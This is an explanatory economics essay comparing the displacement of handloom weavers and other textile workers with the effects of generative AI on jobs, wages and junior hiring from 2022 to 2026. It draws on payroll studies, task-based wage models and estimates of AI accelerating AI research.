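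The timing also fits poorly with the argument about power. Average real wages rose by 17% in the 1840s, when most working men still could not vote and the cotton unions were mostly weak. The new demand for labour in the railway age is a likelier cause. Bargaining power may better explain how workers kept and extended their gains later in the century.

Steering technology towards workers' interests also poses a more practical difficulty. An online *Book review* of Frey's history asks whether anyone can tell in advance which inventions will replace workers and which will help them, since a machine that replaces people in one industry makes goods cheaper for others. Spinning machines, for example, replaced spinners but raised weavers' incomes. Even an inventor's purpose is an unreliable guide. Roberts designed the self-acting mule to do without spinners, but Lancashire mills kept them.

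### Why a government might block a machine

In *The Technology Trap* (2019), Frey replied to the economist who saw no cause for alarm. The title refers to the centuries before the Industrial Revolution, when rulers often blocked labour-saving machines because they feared unrest and because craft guilds had political influence, which kept growth slow. In the best-known story, Elizabeth I refused William Lee a patent for his stocking frame in 1589, reputedly saying that it would turn her poor subjects into beggars. Frey argues that Britain escaped the trap because its government began to side with manufacturers against rioters.

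Carl Benedikt Frey does not regard the Luddites as irrational. In the Aviva Investors interview *The technology trap* (2019), he says that cheaper textiles came nowhere near making up for the income the Luddites lost. By the twentieth century people had seen wages rise and were much readier to accept machines. Mass production also needed a great deal of factory labour, and until American manufacturing employment peaked in 1979, many people without a college education earned a middle-class living in factories. Robots and other automation have since removed many of those jobs, and people who lose out today can vote, which the Luddites could not.

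Frey argues that a democracy could fall back into the trap even if AI did not cause permanent unemployment, if enough people lost out for long enough and elected governments that promised to stop the machines. His proposals to make the losses bearable include wage insurance for people who have to take worse-paid jobs, tax credits for low earners, vouchers to help the unemployed move, and more housing in the cities where new jobs appear. He opposes taxes on robots because they would fall on the source of growth.

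Some of the history behind the trap is open to question. Schneider and Vipond cite research suggesting that guilds supported techniques that strengthened their position and opposed only those that weakened it. The story about Lee is also weak evidence for the trap, because the frame spread regardless of what Elizabeth said, and the Midland Luddites earned their living on it.

Stanford Social Innovation Review also accuses Frey of technological determinism, the belief that technology directs how society develops, and of treating the Luddites as enemies of machines in general. The second criticism is fair for the framework knitters, who chose which frames to break, but much less fair for the Yorkshire croppers. The charge of determinism goes too far. According to a review published by the London School of Economics, Frey's premise is that whether workers lose their jobs to robots depends on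 "the societal distribution of political power".

### Whether the Industrial Revolution is the right comparison

Schneider and Vipond argue that the past fifty years may be the wrong sample for forecasting the effects of AI, although economists usually prefer recent evidence because it is more plentiful and comes from a world more like our own. In their view, early computers mostly helped workers rather than replacing them, and a forecast based on small changes will predict a large one poorly. They imagine an economist in 1750 who has excellent data and modern statistical methods but still could not have foreseen the next hundred years.

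The period from 1750 to 1850 may be the only one in which machines displaced workers on a scale comparable to what technologists now expect. Historians can also follow that change to its end, including what happened to the workers' children and the places where they lived. The record of recent automation is incomplete, and the effects of machines are hard to separate from those of foreign trade.

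Their case matters for policy because governments tend to respond to automation with training, which makes sense if technology always rewards more skill. If it instead makes particular skills worthless and creates unpredictable demand for others, training may prepare people for work that is about to disappear. Old methods can also survive for decades, as sailing ships did alongside steam, so the jobs that depend on them may last longer than forecasters expect.

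Mokyr and colleagues see a reason why the past may be a poor guide to AI. The machines of 1800 replaced strength and dexterity, but they could not read, compare or reason, which left people plenty to do. Mokyr and colleagues write that if AI and robots acquire those abilities, it is "frighteningly plausible that this time will be different". Schneider and Vipond compare the two periods because in both, machines take over something that most work had depended on, muscle then and thinking now.

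Despite that likeness, the two changes may differ in size. Schneider's hand spinners were about 8% of the British population. Frey and Osborne's 47% is the share of jobs that computers might be able to do, not the share that would disappear, but if even half of those jobs went, the loss would be far larger than anything in the textile record. Schneider and Vipond make their claim conditional on technologists' predictions about AI coming true. Even if they do, one earlier case can show what may happen to displaced workers but not how likely it is.

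## AI and the value of different kinds of cognitive work, 2022–2026

In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes text and computer code on request. It runs on a large language model, which learns patterns from enormous amounts of text instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Such systems, called generative AI, could therefore do work that earlier computers could not, including much of what programmers, clerks and copywriters do. So far, people trying to enter these occupations have lost the most, while experienced workers have mostly kept their jobs and pay.

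### Which jobs AI can reach

AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI can do or speed up. Researchers usually rate each of the occupation's tasks listed in O\*NET, an American government database, and combine the ratings. In one widely used set of ratings, which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, AI could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, and at least half of the tasks of about 20%. These scores do not show whether AI will help workers or replace them. A teacher who drafts worksheets with a chatbot could have the same score as a translator whose clients now use one instead.

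Earlier automation mostly took over manual work, whereas AI mostly affects cognitive work. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate 19,200 tasks in 862 occupations. The ratings suggested that AI could do about a third of the tasks, mostly in work such as data analysis and research, and that robots and other machines could do a similar number, mostly in work such as assembly. An AI model's ratings of what AI can do are weak evidence, so other researchers also use records of what people ask chatbots to do.

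Occupations exposed to AI pay more than others on average, according to *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). They also employ more graduates. In the least exposed fifth of American occupations, graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation. But some poorly paid jobs, such as bank teller, receptionist and filing clerk, are also highly exposed. In France, accounting, administrative and secretarial staff are the most exposed. Women hold about 63% of the 4.5 million most exposed French jobs, compared with 49.5% of all jobs, according to *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA* (Loupia, 2026).

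Many jobs exposed to AI need similar skills, so someone who loses one may find that the other jobs that suit their skills are also at risk. Fan estimates that workers make up only about a fifth of the wages they lose to automation and AI by changing occupation. Handloom weavers had the same difficulty in Lancashire villages where most of their neighbours also wove.

### The beginners who gained in 2023

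The first studies of generative AI at work suggested that it would narrow the gap between beginners and experts. In 2023 Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond reported on about 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company, some of whom had an AI assistant that suggested replies. The assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved in an hour by 14% on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced hardly improved. The assistant was trained on the conversations of the best agents and passed on their habits. In experiments that year with professional writers and management consultants, the weaker performers also gained most.

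A trial with small businesses in Kenya had a different result. Owners who were already doing well profited from an AI adviser, but struggling owners did worse with it. They apparently got little use from good advice because they could not judge which of it to follow.

The tools have also changed since 2023. An assistant that suggests replies needs somebody to send them, but an AI agent can carry out a whole job by itself. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, the MIT economists Autor and Thompson (2026) recall that teams of a person and a computer could briefly beat either one alone at chess, until computers improved so much that the person added nothing. They think customer service may be going the same way.

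Employment figures for customer service are consistent with this. According to SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, the number of young American customer-service workers has fallen since ChatGPT appeared, while the number of older ones has held steady or grown. Yet this is the occupation in which AI had helped beginners most.

The two findings are compatible. If a company has a fixed number of complaints to answer and each agent answers 14% more, 88 agents can do the work of 100. The least painful way to cut twelve jobs is to stop replacing agents who leave. The company then hires fewer beginners, even though each one is more useful than before.

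### Fewer openings for young workers

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used its records to track 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure and analysed each age group separately.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three groups rose by about 10%. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The same calculation gave 15% with data up to July 2025.

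Older workers had no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment grew by 6% in the whole sample and by 4% in the most exposed group, so the records show no wave of job losses. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, but those already in these jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before.

Base pay hardly changed either, for people who stayed in their jobs or for young people starting new ones. The records leave out bonuses, overtime and company shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs exposed to AI, so they could miss some of the change in pay. Even so, the difficulty of getting into these jobs has clearly changed more than pay. Handloom weavers lost pay instead, because almost anyone could take up the trade.

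Young workers fared worst in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI. Anthropic, an American AI company, publishes figures on whether people have its model Claude do a task for them or work through the task with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared these figures with the payroll records. Employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds was about ten percentage points lower in occupations where the share of people handing tasks to Claude was one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) higher. The effect shrank steadily with age. Working through tasks with Claude had no such link with falling employment, and workers over 40 did slightly better in occupations where it was common.

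One explanation is that AI has learnt the same things as a new graduate. Textbooks and courses teach codified knowledge, which can be written down and is plentiful in the text used to train the models. Experienced workers also have tacit knowledge, which they learnt on the job and could not easily explain. The payroll data support this idea only weakly, because the link between codified knowledge and slow hiring is no longer statistically significant after controlling for education. Autor and Thompson also point out that modern AI can learn from examples without being given explicit rules. If so, tacit knowledge may protect experienced workers only for a while.

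France shows a similar pattern. Banque de France's *Generative AI*, which the economist Antonin Bergeaud and four colleagues published in October 2026, reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. Fewer contracts also ended, and total employment did not differ clearly between firms that use AI heavily and other firms. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall for people aged 21 to 29 at 75,000 permanent contracts a year.

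The lack of an effect on total employment so far is not surprising. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed French firms with at least 20 employees in spring 2026 and found that 67% used generative AI, but only 31% of those firms had already seen productivity gains.

According to SIEPR, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022.

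### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

According to Fortune (2026), critics objected as soon as the first version of the payroll study appeared in August 2025. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and firms hire less when borrowing is expensive. Technology companies had also hired many people during the pandemic and later cut back. Either change could have hurt young office workers even without AI.

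Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations by comparing otherwise similar occupations. The table shows, in percentage points, how far employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind growth in the least exposed fifth. The two columns use different sets of firms.

| Allowing for | Firms tracked since 2018 | Firms tracked since 2021 |
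|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of graduates | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing but has little exposure to AI. This test may miss how higher rates affected office work, because its measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from periods before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods.

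Over-hiring explains the early part of the decline. Exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic, and by mid-2020 young people's employment in them had gained about 13 points on the least exposed jobs. That gain had disappeared by November 2022. If the decline had only been a correction, it should have stopped there, but young people's relative employment in exposed occupations kept falling, to about 17 points below its pre-pandemic level. Leaving out computer occupations or technology firms hardly changes the result.

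Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Some jobs are both easy to do from home and easy to automate, and firms may be reluctant to train beginners they seldom meet. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) links this overlap to a 28% fall in junior hiring in French office jobs. Using online profiles and job advertisements, Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI in the United States. The payroll records do not support their finding, since AI-exposed occupations that people cannot do from home also have fewer young workers.

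Allowing for the share of graduates makes the most difference, cutting the gap by half or more. With all three allowances, the remaining gap is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Graduates may have suffered for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case the smaller estimates are better. Or AI may do exactly the work that graduates train for, in which case allowing for education removes part of the effect being measured. The payroll data alone can't show which explanation is right.

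The 19% figure is probably too high for the country as a whole, because ADP's clients are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. The American Community Survey, a national survey, shows a gap of only 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in ADP's payroll records.

AI probably caused part of the gap, mainly because the decline has lasted so long and is steepest where people hand tasks over to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the figures as descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. Evidence from computer programming also supports this explanation. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, notes that employment in the industry has fallen in both France and the United States while its output has grown. But DG Trésor, the economics department of the French finance ministry,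 warns that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they wanted for other reasons.

### Automating the easy part or the hard part

Exposure scores measure how many of a job's tasks AI can do. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that which tasks AI can do matters more than how many. Most jobs mix expert tasks, which take training, with tasks that almost anyone could do. If a machine takes over the easy tasks, the worker spends more time on the expert ones, so pay rises and fewer people qualify. If it takes over the expert tasks, more people can do what is left, so employment grows and pay falls.

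Two American office jobs that computers changed between 1980 and 2018 illustrate this. Both involved a lot of routine work, and inventory clerks earned more in 1980.

| | Accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| What computers took over | Basic bookkeeping and filing | Tracking stock and working out prices |
| What was left | Finding and resolving discrepancies | Counting, weighing and shelving |
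| Number employed | 1.62 million, falling to 1.11 million | 0.54 million, rising to 1.48 million |
| Real hourly pay | $13.07, rising to $18.17 | $14.30, falling to $12.43 |

By 2018, accounting clerks earned nearly 50% more than inventory clerks. Counting the tasks that computers had taken over would not have predicted this gap.

To check the pattern more widely, Autor and Thompson compared 303 occupations over the same period. They measured how much expertise a task required by the rarity and specialisation of the words in its official description. When a job's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by about 18%, and employment tended to fall. Pay and employment both grew in jobs that simply gained tasks.

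The account explains falling entry requirements better than rising ones. A job becomes easier to enter when its hardest task disappears. But accounting software did not make discrepancies harder to resolve, so it is less obvious why fewer people should qualify as accounting clerks. Each clerk could also handle more accounts, so employers may have needed fewer clerks. Autor and Thompson acknowledge this possibility, but their model rules it out by assuming that when the price of an occupation's output falls, demand for it rises more than proportionally. Bessen's figures for cloth, steel and cars show that this assumption can fail. Online shopping must also have created many of the new inventory jobs, whatever skill they required.

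In their later essay, they apply the idea to AI. Writing standard code is the easy part of a senior programmer's job, so AI leaves more time for design and should raise pay. For a junior programmer, the same code is the expert part, so entry-level pay should fall, though the number of entrants may grow as people with ideas and little technical training move in. Similarly, if AI can diagnose illness, doctors may lose some of their pay advantage while nurse practitioners take on work that only doctors could do, provided the rules allow it.

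So far the prediction about junior programmers looks wrong. In the payroll records, young people's employment fell in exposed occupations, but their pay did not. Young software developers' pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' for a time after ChatGPT's release, perhaps because firms had stopped hiring the lowest-paid ones. Pay often adjusts slowly, so it could still fall. It is also possible that employers see junior and senior programmers as one occupation in which AI now does the easy part. That would explain why beginners find it harder to get hired, but senior pay should then have risen, and there is little sign of that in base salaries.

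Autor and Thompson also use the handloom weavers as an example of experts whose skill lost its value, but the weavers fit poorly because plain weaving was quick to learn. The croppers are a better example, since shearing machines took much less skill to use than hand shears.

### Whether judgement keeps its price

Many people expect AI to carry out tasks while humans continue to make the judgements. Autor and Thompson suggest that human judgement may become more important, because somebody has to decide which problems AI should solve. De Prony's leading mathematicians had a similar role in the 1790s, when they chose the formulas and left the sums to others.

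*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this idea on AI research itself. Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to pick good problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and *TasteVal* tested the last two. In eight research tasks, such as training a small language model as well as possible, a human or AI researcher described experiments to an AI programmer, which wrote the code, ran it and reported back. Everyone had up to 40 hours on one specialised chip and the same AI programmer, so coding skill could not decide the result.

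Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at leading AI companies, and paid them to read up on the subject first. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. Jaffe and Sherburn scored each AI model by how much chip time it saved. A model that matched the expert's result in 20 hours of chip time, when the expert had needed 40, would score 2.

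Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, scored 2.3 (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37), while GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, including the expert's salary. At those prices, a laboratory has little reason to pay a person to design experiments of this kind unless the person contributes something the model cannot.

The AI programmer was not essential to this. An earlier model, Opus 4.8, scored 0.80 when it designed the experiments and also wrote and ran the code, compared with 0.84 when the two jobs were separate. Working alone cost about half as much.

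Unlike much real research, the tasks had a clear and quick measure of success. In four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two slightly older models, which then had to work out what a good result would be. The models' scores roughly halved. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts were never tested without the scoring method, so the result does not show that people would have done better.

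Models were also worse than the strongest experts at telling a real improvement from luck. Those experts began by measuring how much results varied from run to run and ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

None of the 540 final entries from AI models contained a wholly new idea, and neither did any of the experts' entries. Of the experts' entries, 20% used a known recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% altered a known method. People may still be better at invention, but these tasks gave no evidence of it.

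Judgement therefore involves several skills, and AI can have some without having others. AI now makes some decisions better and far more cheaply than experts when a score can quickly show whether the decision was right. The test did not cover choosing which problem deserves the effort, where the expectation about judgement is still plausible. Nobody has yet connected these results to researchers' pay.

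Another way to look for changes in the value of judgement is to see who does the thinking in a team. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) covers 117,211 papers published in *PLOS ONE* between 2018 and 2025. The journal requires authors to state who did what, from forming the idea to writing the text. Bianchini and Coroama grouped these roles into six kinds of work and compared the years after ChatGPT's release with the earlier trend.

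Between 2022 and 2025, the share of a team that helped form ideas and methods fell by 2.6 percentage points, and the share that helped with writing fell by 2.7 points. In a team of ten, the first drop is equivalent to about one fewer person contributing to the ideas in every four papers. Each author also did slightly fewer kinds of work, although AI could in principle let scientists do more, and co-authors' roles overlapped less.

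Bianchini and Coroama expected the largest changes in analysis, coding and writing, and smaller ones in ideas. They were right about writing, but participation in data work and coding had returned to its 2022 level by 2025. The number of people who share in the thinking has therefore fallen more than the number who handle the data. Ideas have not necessarily lost value. If one scientist with a chatbot can now do what three did in discussion, that scientist may gain control and standing while the other two lose their part in the thinking.

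The evidence is suggestive at most. Every team had access to ChatGPT from the same date, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Authors report their own roles in the statements, which show who took part but not how much each person did.

Nearly all the change came from new teams, whose members had never published together as a group, while established teams did not clearly change their habits. Similarly, American firms in the payroll records kept their experienced staff and changed how many beginners they hired.

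## Where the comparison between textile machines and AI holds and where it fails

ChatGPT is only four years old, too recent to show where AI will leave the people whose work it does, so economists use models and historical comparisons. Crafts objects to comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution because Britain's output grew slowly and labour's share of income hardly changed between 1770 and 1860. His objection is sound for national averages. For a particular trade, other factors matter more, such as which tasks are left for people and how quickly employers adopt the machine, and the textile record is a better guide to some of these than to others.

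### Whether people will do the new jobs

A power loom could only weave. Mills needed people to mend its threads, repair it and supervise the weavers, and only people could do these jobs, including the new ones. AI companies are trying to build systems that could learn new jobs too. According to Schneider and Vipond, the fear of permanent technological unemployment rests on this possibility, which scholars have taken seriously again only since the 2010s. They cite a poll in which 35–40% of leading economists agreed that AI would increase long-term unemployment.

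Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, is not worried about jobs. Asked whether this time is different, he answers "basically: No" in Aventine's interview *What History Tells Us About the Promise of AI* (2025). His grandmother could not have understood in 1910 what a video game designer was, and he expects people in 2100 to have jobs that nobody can imagine now. But his 2015 article with two co-authors made an exception for machines that could read, compare and reason, all of which AI models now do.

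In *The Optimistic Economist* (Kulke, 2026), a profile in his university's magazine, he gave a reason for setting that exception aside. He said AI "cannot replace human intelligence" because it lacks human drives, and asked whether it could compose a symphony while suffering from unrequited love, as Berlioz did. Perhaps it couldn't, but a company that wants music for an advertisement does not need a composer who has felt that way. The argument holds for work whose buyers care who made it, and video game design is not obviously such work.

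Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, take the opposite view of new jobs. They break all work into tiny tasks that never change, and treat a new job as a new combination of old tasks. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI, decides what the output should be, writes a prompt, reads the result and judges whether to try again. People did all these things long before generative AI existed. An AI that could do every tiny task could therefore do any new job as soon as somebody thought of it.

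This argument is stronger than Mokyr's because it does not depend on guessing what the new jobs will be. Its weak point is the step from small tasks to whole jobs. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers rejected research papers by leading AI agents, although AI has improved rapidly on tasks whose success is easy to check. Much work is also physical. The IMF article points out that machines would have to poach eggs, cut hair and soothe crying toddlers before they could take over completely.

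History therefore supports a forecast that AI will lead to new kinds of work, but not that people will do that work. Researchers could test whether they do by listing the kinds of work that first appeared after 2022 and checking, a few years later, whether employers still pay people to do them.

### Wages when machines can do nearly everything

Korinek and Suh model the road to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task a person can. They divide work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs for each one. As computers improve, machines can do more of them. At first this raises wages, because the economy becomes richer and still needs people for the remaining tasks. Later, wages fall because too many people compete for the few tasks left.

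An invented example follows the same logic. An economy has 20 machines for each worker. A machine does as much as a person at any task it can do, and buyers always spend the same amount on each task. If k is the number of machines per worker and s the share of tasks that only people can do, then

output per worker = (k ÷ (1 − s))^(1 − s) × (1 ÷ s)^s

wage = s × output per worker

The table takes what a worker would make and earn with no machines as 1.

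| Tasks that only people can do | Output per worker | Labour's share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 3.0 | 80% | 2.4 |
| 60% | 6.5 | 60% | 3.9 |
| 40% | 11.8 | 40% | 4.7 |
| 20% | 18.1 | 20% | 3.6 |
| 10% | 20.5 | 10% | 2.1 |
| None | 21.0 | 5% | 1.0 |

As machines take over more tasks, output keeps rising, but the wage peaks when people still do about two-fifths of the tasks. In the last row, a worker is worth exactly as much as one machine. Extra machines help workers only while people still have some tasks to do. Going from 20 machines per worker to 100 raises the wage from 3.6 to 13.1 if people still do 20% of the tasks, but if machines can do everything, the wage stays at 1 however many machines there are.

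Korinek and Suh's scenarios differ mainly in how long the list of hard tasks is. If the list is endless and enough of the tasks are very hard, wages can rise forever. In two scenarios the list runs out, after 20 years in one and five in the other, the limits of a 2023 estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Output then grows about ten times as fast as usual, and wages collapse as the economy approaches full automation. In the remaining scenario, AI quickly automates office work but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse, then recover once the economy has built enough capital. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes this as a race in which automation pulls wages down and new capital pushes them up.

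The scenario with a recovery is close to Allen's explanation of Engels' pause. The two scenarios in which the list runs out have no counterpart in the nineteenth century, so the later rise in British wages is not evidence for or against them.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, who built the task model with Acemoglu and sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, is calmer about wages. He assumes that AGI arrives and that computing power keeps growing. In his model, growth requires more bottleneck work, such as producing energy, but not more supplementary work, such as hospitality. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, and a worker is then worth the computing power they save. If an hour of accounting takes a machine £30 of computing, no accountant can earn more than £30 an hour. Pay for supplementary work has the same kind of ceiling, because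 employers would switch to machines if workers charged more.

The ceiling could be low. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test of AI research skills, a run with the best AI model cost about a thirtieth as much as one with a human expert.

Restrepo also finds that labour's share of income falls towards zero, because computing power grows without limit and the workforce does not. The highest that labour's share can be is

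computing power needed to replace all workers ÷ (that amount + the power of all computers)

He puts the power of all computers at about 10²¹ calculations a second, and that of one human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If replacing a person took even 10¹⁶, replacing eight billion people would take 8 × 10²⁵, about 80,000 times the power of all the computers in the world. Labour's share could then still be close to 100% when AGI arrived, and would fall only as companies built more chips. Machines may need much less computing than a brain to do the same job, in which case labour's share would fall sooner.

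Restrepo proves that workers as a group would still earn at least as much with AGI as they did before computers. Suppose a small cross-section of the workforce moved to a zone without AGI, worked in the old way, and produced what they used to produce. If their work had added less than that to output outside the zone, moving them would raise total output. A competitive economy would already have made any such change, so workers outside the zone must be earning at least their old wages.

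This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's collapse in wages because Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing power at all, as in the first row of the table. The wage in the last row is no lower than in the first, but it is far below the 4.7 in the middle. People in 2026 already work with computers, so the proof does not imply that they will keep their present pay.

The zone would also need land and energy. Restrepo accepts that his argument about wages fails if the AGI economy competes for such scarce resources, though he thinks wages and land income combined would still rise. Few handloom weavers had land, so a combined rise of this kind would have done little for them.

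In Restrepo's model, if computing power limits automation, employers automate a task only once they have computing to spare, and total wages grow gradually. If knowing how to automate is the limit, employers adopt each breakthrough at once, and pay can drop suddenly. Workers whose skill machines cannot yet copy may earn a large premium until their last task is automated. Handloom weavers earned such a premium for about twenty years, but they lost most of it before power looms spread, because so many people took up weaving. Restrepo's model can't produce that kind of fall because it fixes the number of people with each skill, so the weavers' experience is a better guide for trades that are quick to learn.

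### Higher pay from a smaller share

*Resolving the automation paradox*, a working paper from January 2026, argues that a fall in labour's share is more likely to raise workers' pay than to lower it, though people who worry about AI and wages often assume it must hurt workers. The paper shows that in a competitive economy, wages are highest at one particular labour share, which depends only on the amount of capital per worker. If the actual share is above that level, further automation raises wages while lowering the share. The paper estimates that this is the case in the United States and in all eleven other industrialised countries it covers. It attributes 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in labour's share.

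The table shows the same pattern. When labour's share falls from 60% to 40%, the wage rises from 3.9 to 4.7. With only five machines per worker, however, the wage would be highest at a labour share of about 55%, and the same fall would lower pay by 8%. The prediction for AI therefore depends on measuring a country's capital correctly and on how far automation goes. Once labour's share drops below the level at which wages are highest, further automation lowers wages.

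British history can't test the claim, because labour's share hardly changed. The result also concerns average pay, which rose slowly in Britain while weavers' pay collapsed. The paper predicts serious social and political problems even where wages rise. A falling labour share alongside rising pay in ordinary jobs would support the claim. If labour's share and ordinary pay both fell in a competitive economy, automation would probably have gone beyond the optimal level.

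### Decades for the loom, perhaps years for AI

Edmund Cartwright started work on his power loom in 1784. Power looms wove 10% of British cotton cloth in 1820 and 95% in 1845, so even the fast part of the change took 25 years. If careers last forty years, about 2.5% of a trade's workers retire each year, and the trade can shrink at that rate without forcing anyone out. The number of handloom weavers fell by about 9% a year between 1832 and 1850, which was still too fast for retirement alone to absorb.

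AI is improving much faster than the loom did. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that METR's team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current speed-up. The estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the test scores, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

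Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, reacted strongly. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast, or about 80% of a doubling (2^0.8). They now all think it likely that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company would rather depend on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounded, though she calls the extrapolation naive.

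These forecasts depend heavily on one estimate. If the overall speed-up is 1.4-fold and AI accounts for 80% of it, AI alone makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. As recently as August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their dates had changed little. Even the boldest version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in their earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

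Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will determine how quickly it has effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. METR's evidence does not contradict them, because it comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI belongs with technologies such as electricity and the internet, which were transformative but remained under human control.

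The power loom partly supports the view that adoption takes time, since Britain had only 2,400 of them in 1813, almost thirty years after Cartwright began work on his. But early looms spread slowly mainly because they were barely profitable. A much faster loom appeared in 1822, and the number of looms rose from about 14,000 in 1820 to about 100,000 by the early 1830s. A company can start using an AI model without putting up a building or installing an engine. In the French survey from spring 2026, two-thirds of firms used generative AI, but fewer than a third of those had seen productivity gains. AI is therefore reaching workplaces faster than the loom did, though its benefits are lagging behind its use.

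Mokyr is more concerned about the speed of technological change than about its effect on jobs. In *The Past and Future of Innovation*, the slides for his Nobel lecture, Mokyr (2025) wrote that institutions had usually adapted to new technology in the past, "but slowly". He noted that living things can adapt to a changing environment if it does not change too quickly, but that a sudden shock can cause mass extinction. He worried that technological change was accelerating and that politics might become too polarised for institutions to keep up.

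*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) suggests a test of whether AI has broken with earlier technologies. If labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years, it has not, but if they are overwhelmed within months, a break is more likely. The loom would clearly not count as a break under this test, yet it ruined the weavers, so the test is a poor guide for workers. A more useful sign would be the number of experienced people in exposed jobs falling faster than retirement would explain. In the American payroll records up to June 2026, the number of 35- to 49-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was still growing.

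### The next scarce stage

Cheap yarn made weavers scarce and well paid, and their high pay made even a slow power loom worth buying. AI has made code much cheaper to write. If the textile pattern holds, the work next to coding, such as deciding what to build and checking the result, should become scarce and expensive, and developers should then try to automate it.

The first step is a matter of arithmetic. Thomas Kwa has applied it to AI research, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Suppose that coding takes half of a researcher's time, other work takes the other half, and neither can substitute for the other. If coding becomes c times as fast, the whole job becomes

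1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ c)

times as fast. Coding that is ten times as fast speeds up the job by 1.8 times, and even free code could only double it. Everything beyond that depends on the other half of the work.

People who do the other half will not necessarily be paid more. Merchants competed for weavers because each additional weaver let them sell more cloth. The American payroll records show little sign of a similar rise in senior programmers' base pay, though they leave out bonuses and shares, where a rise might appear first. Employers may also already have enough experienced people, since they have cut back on hiring beginners instead.

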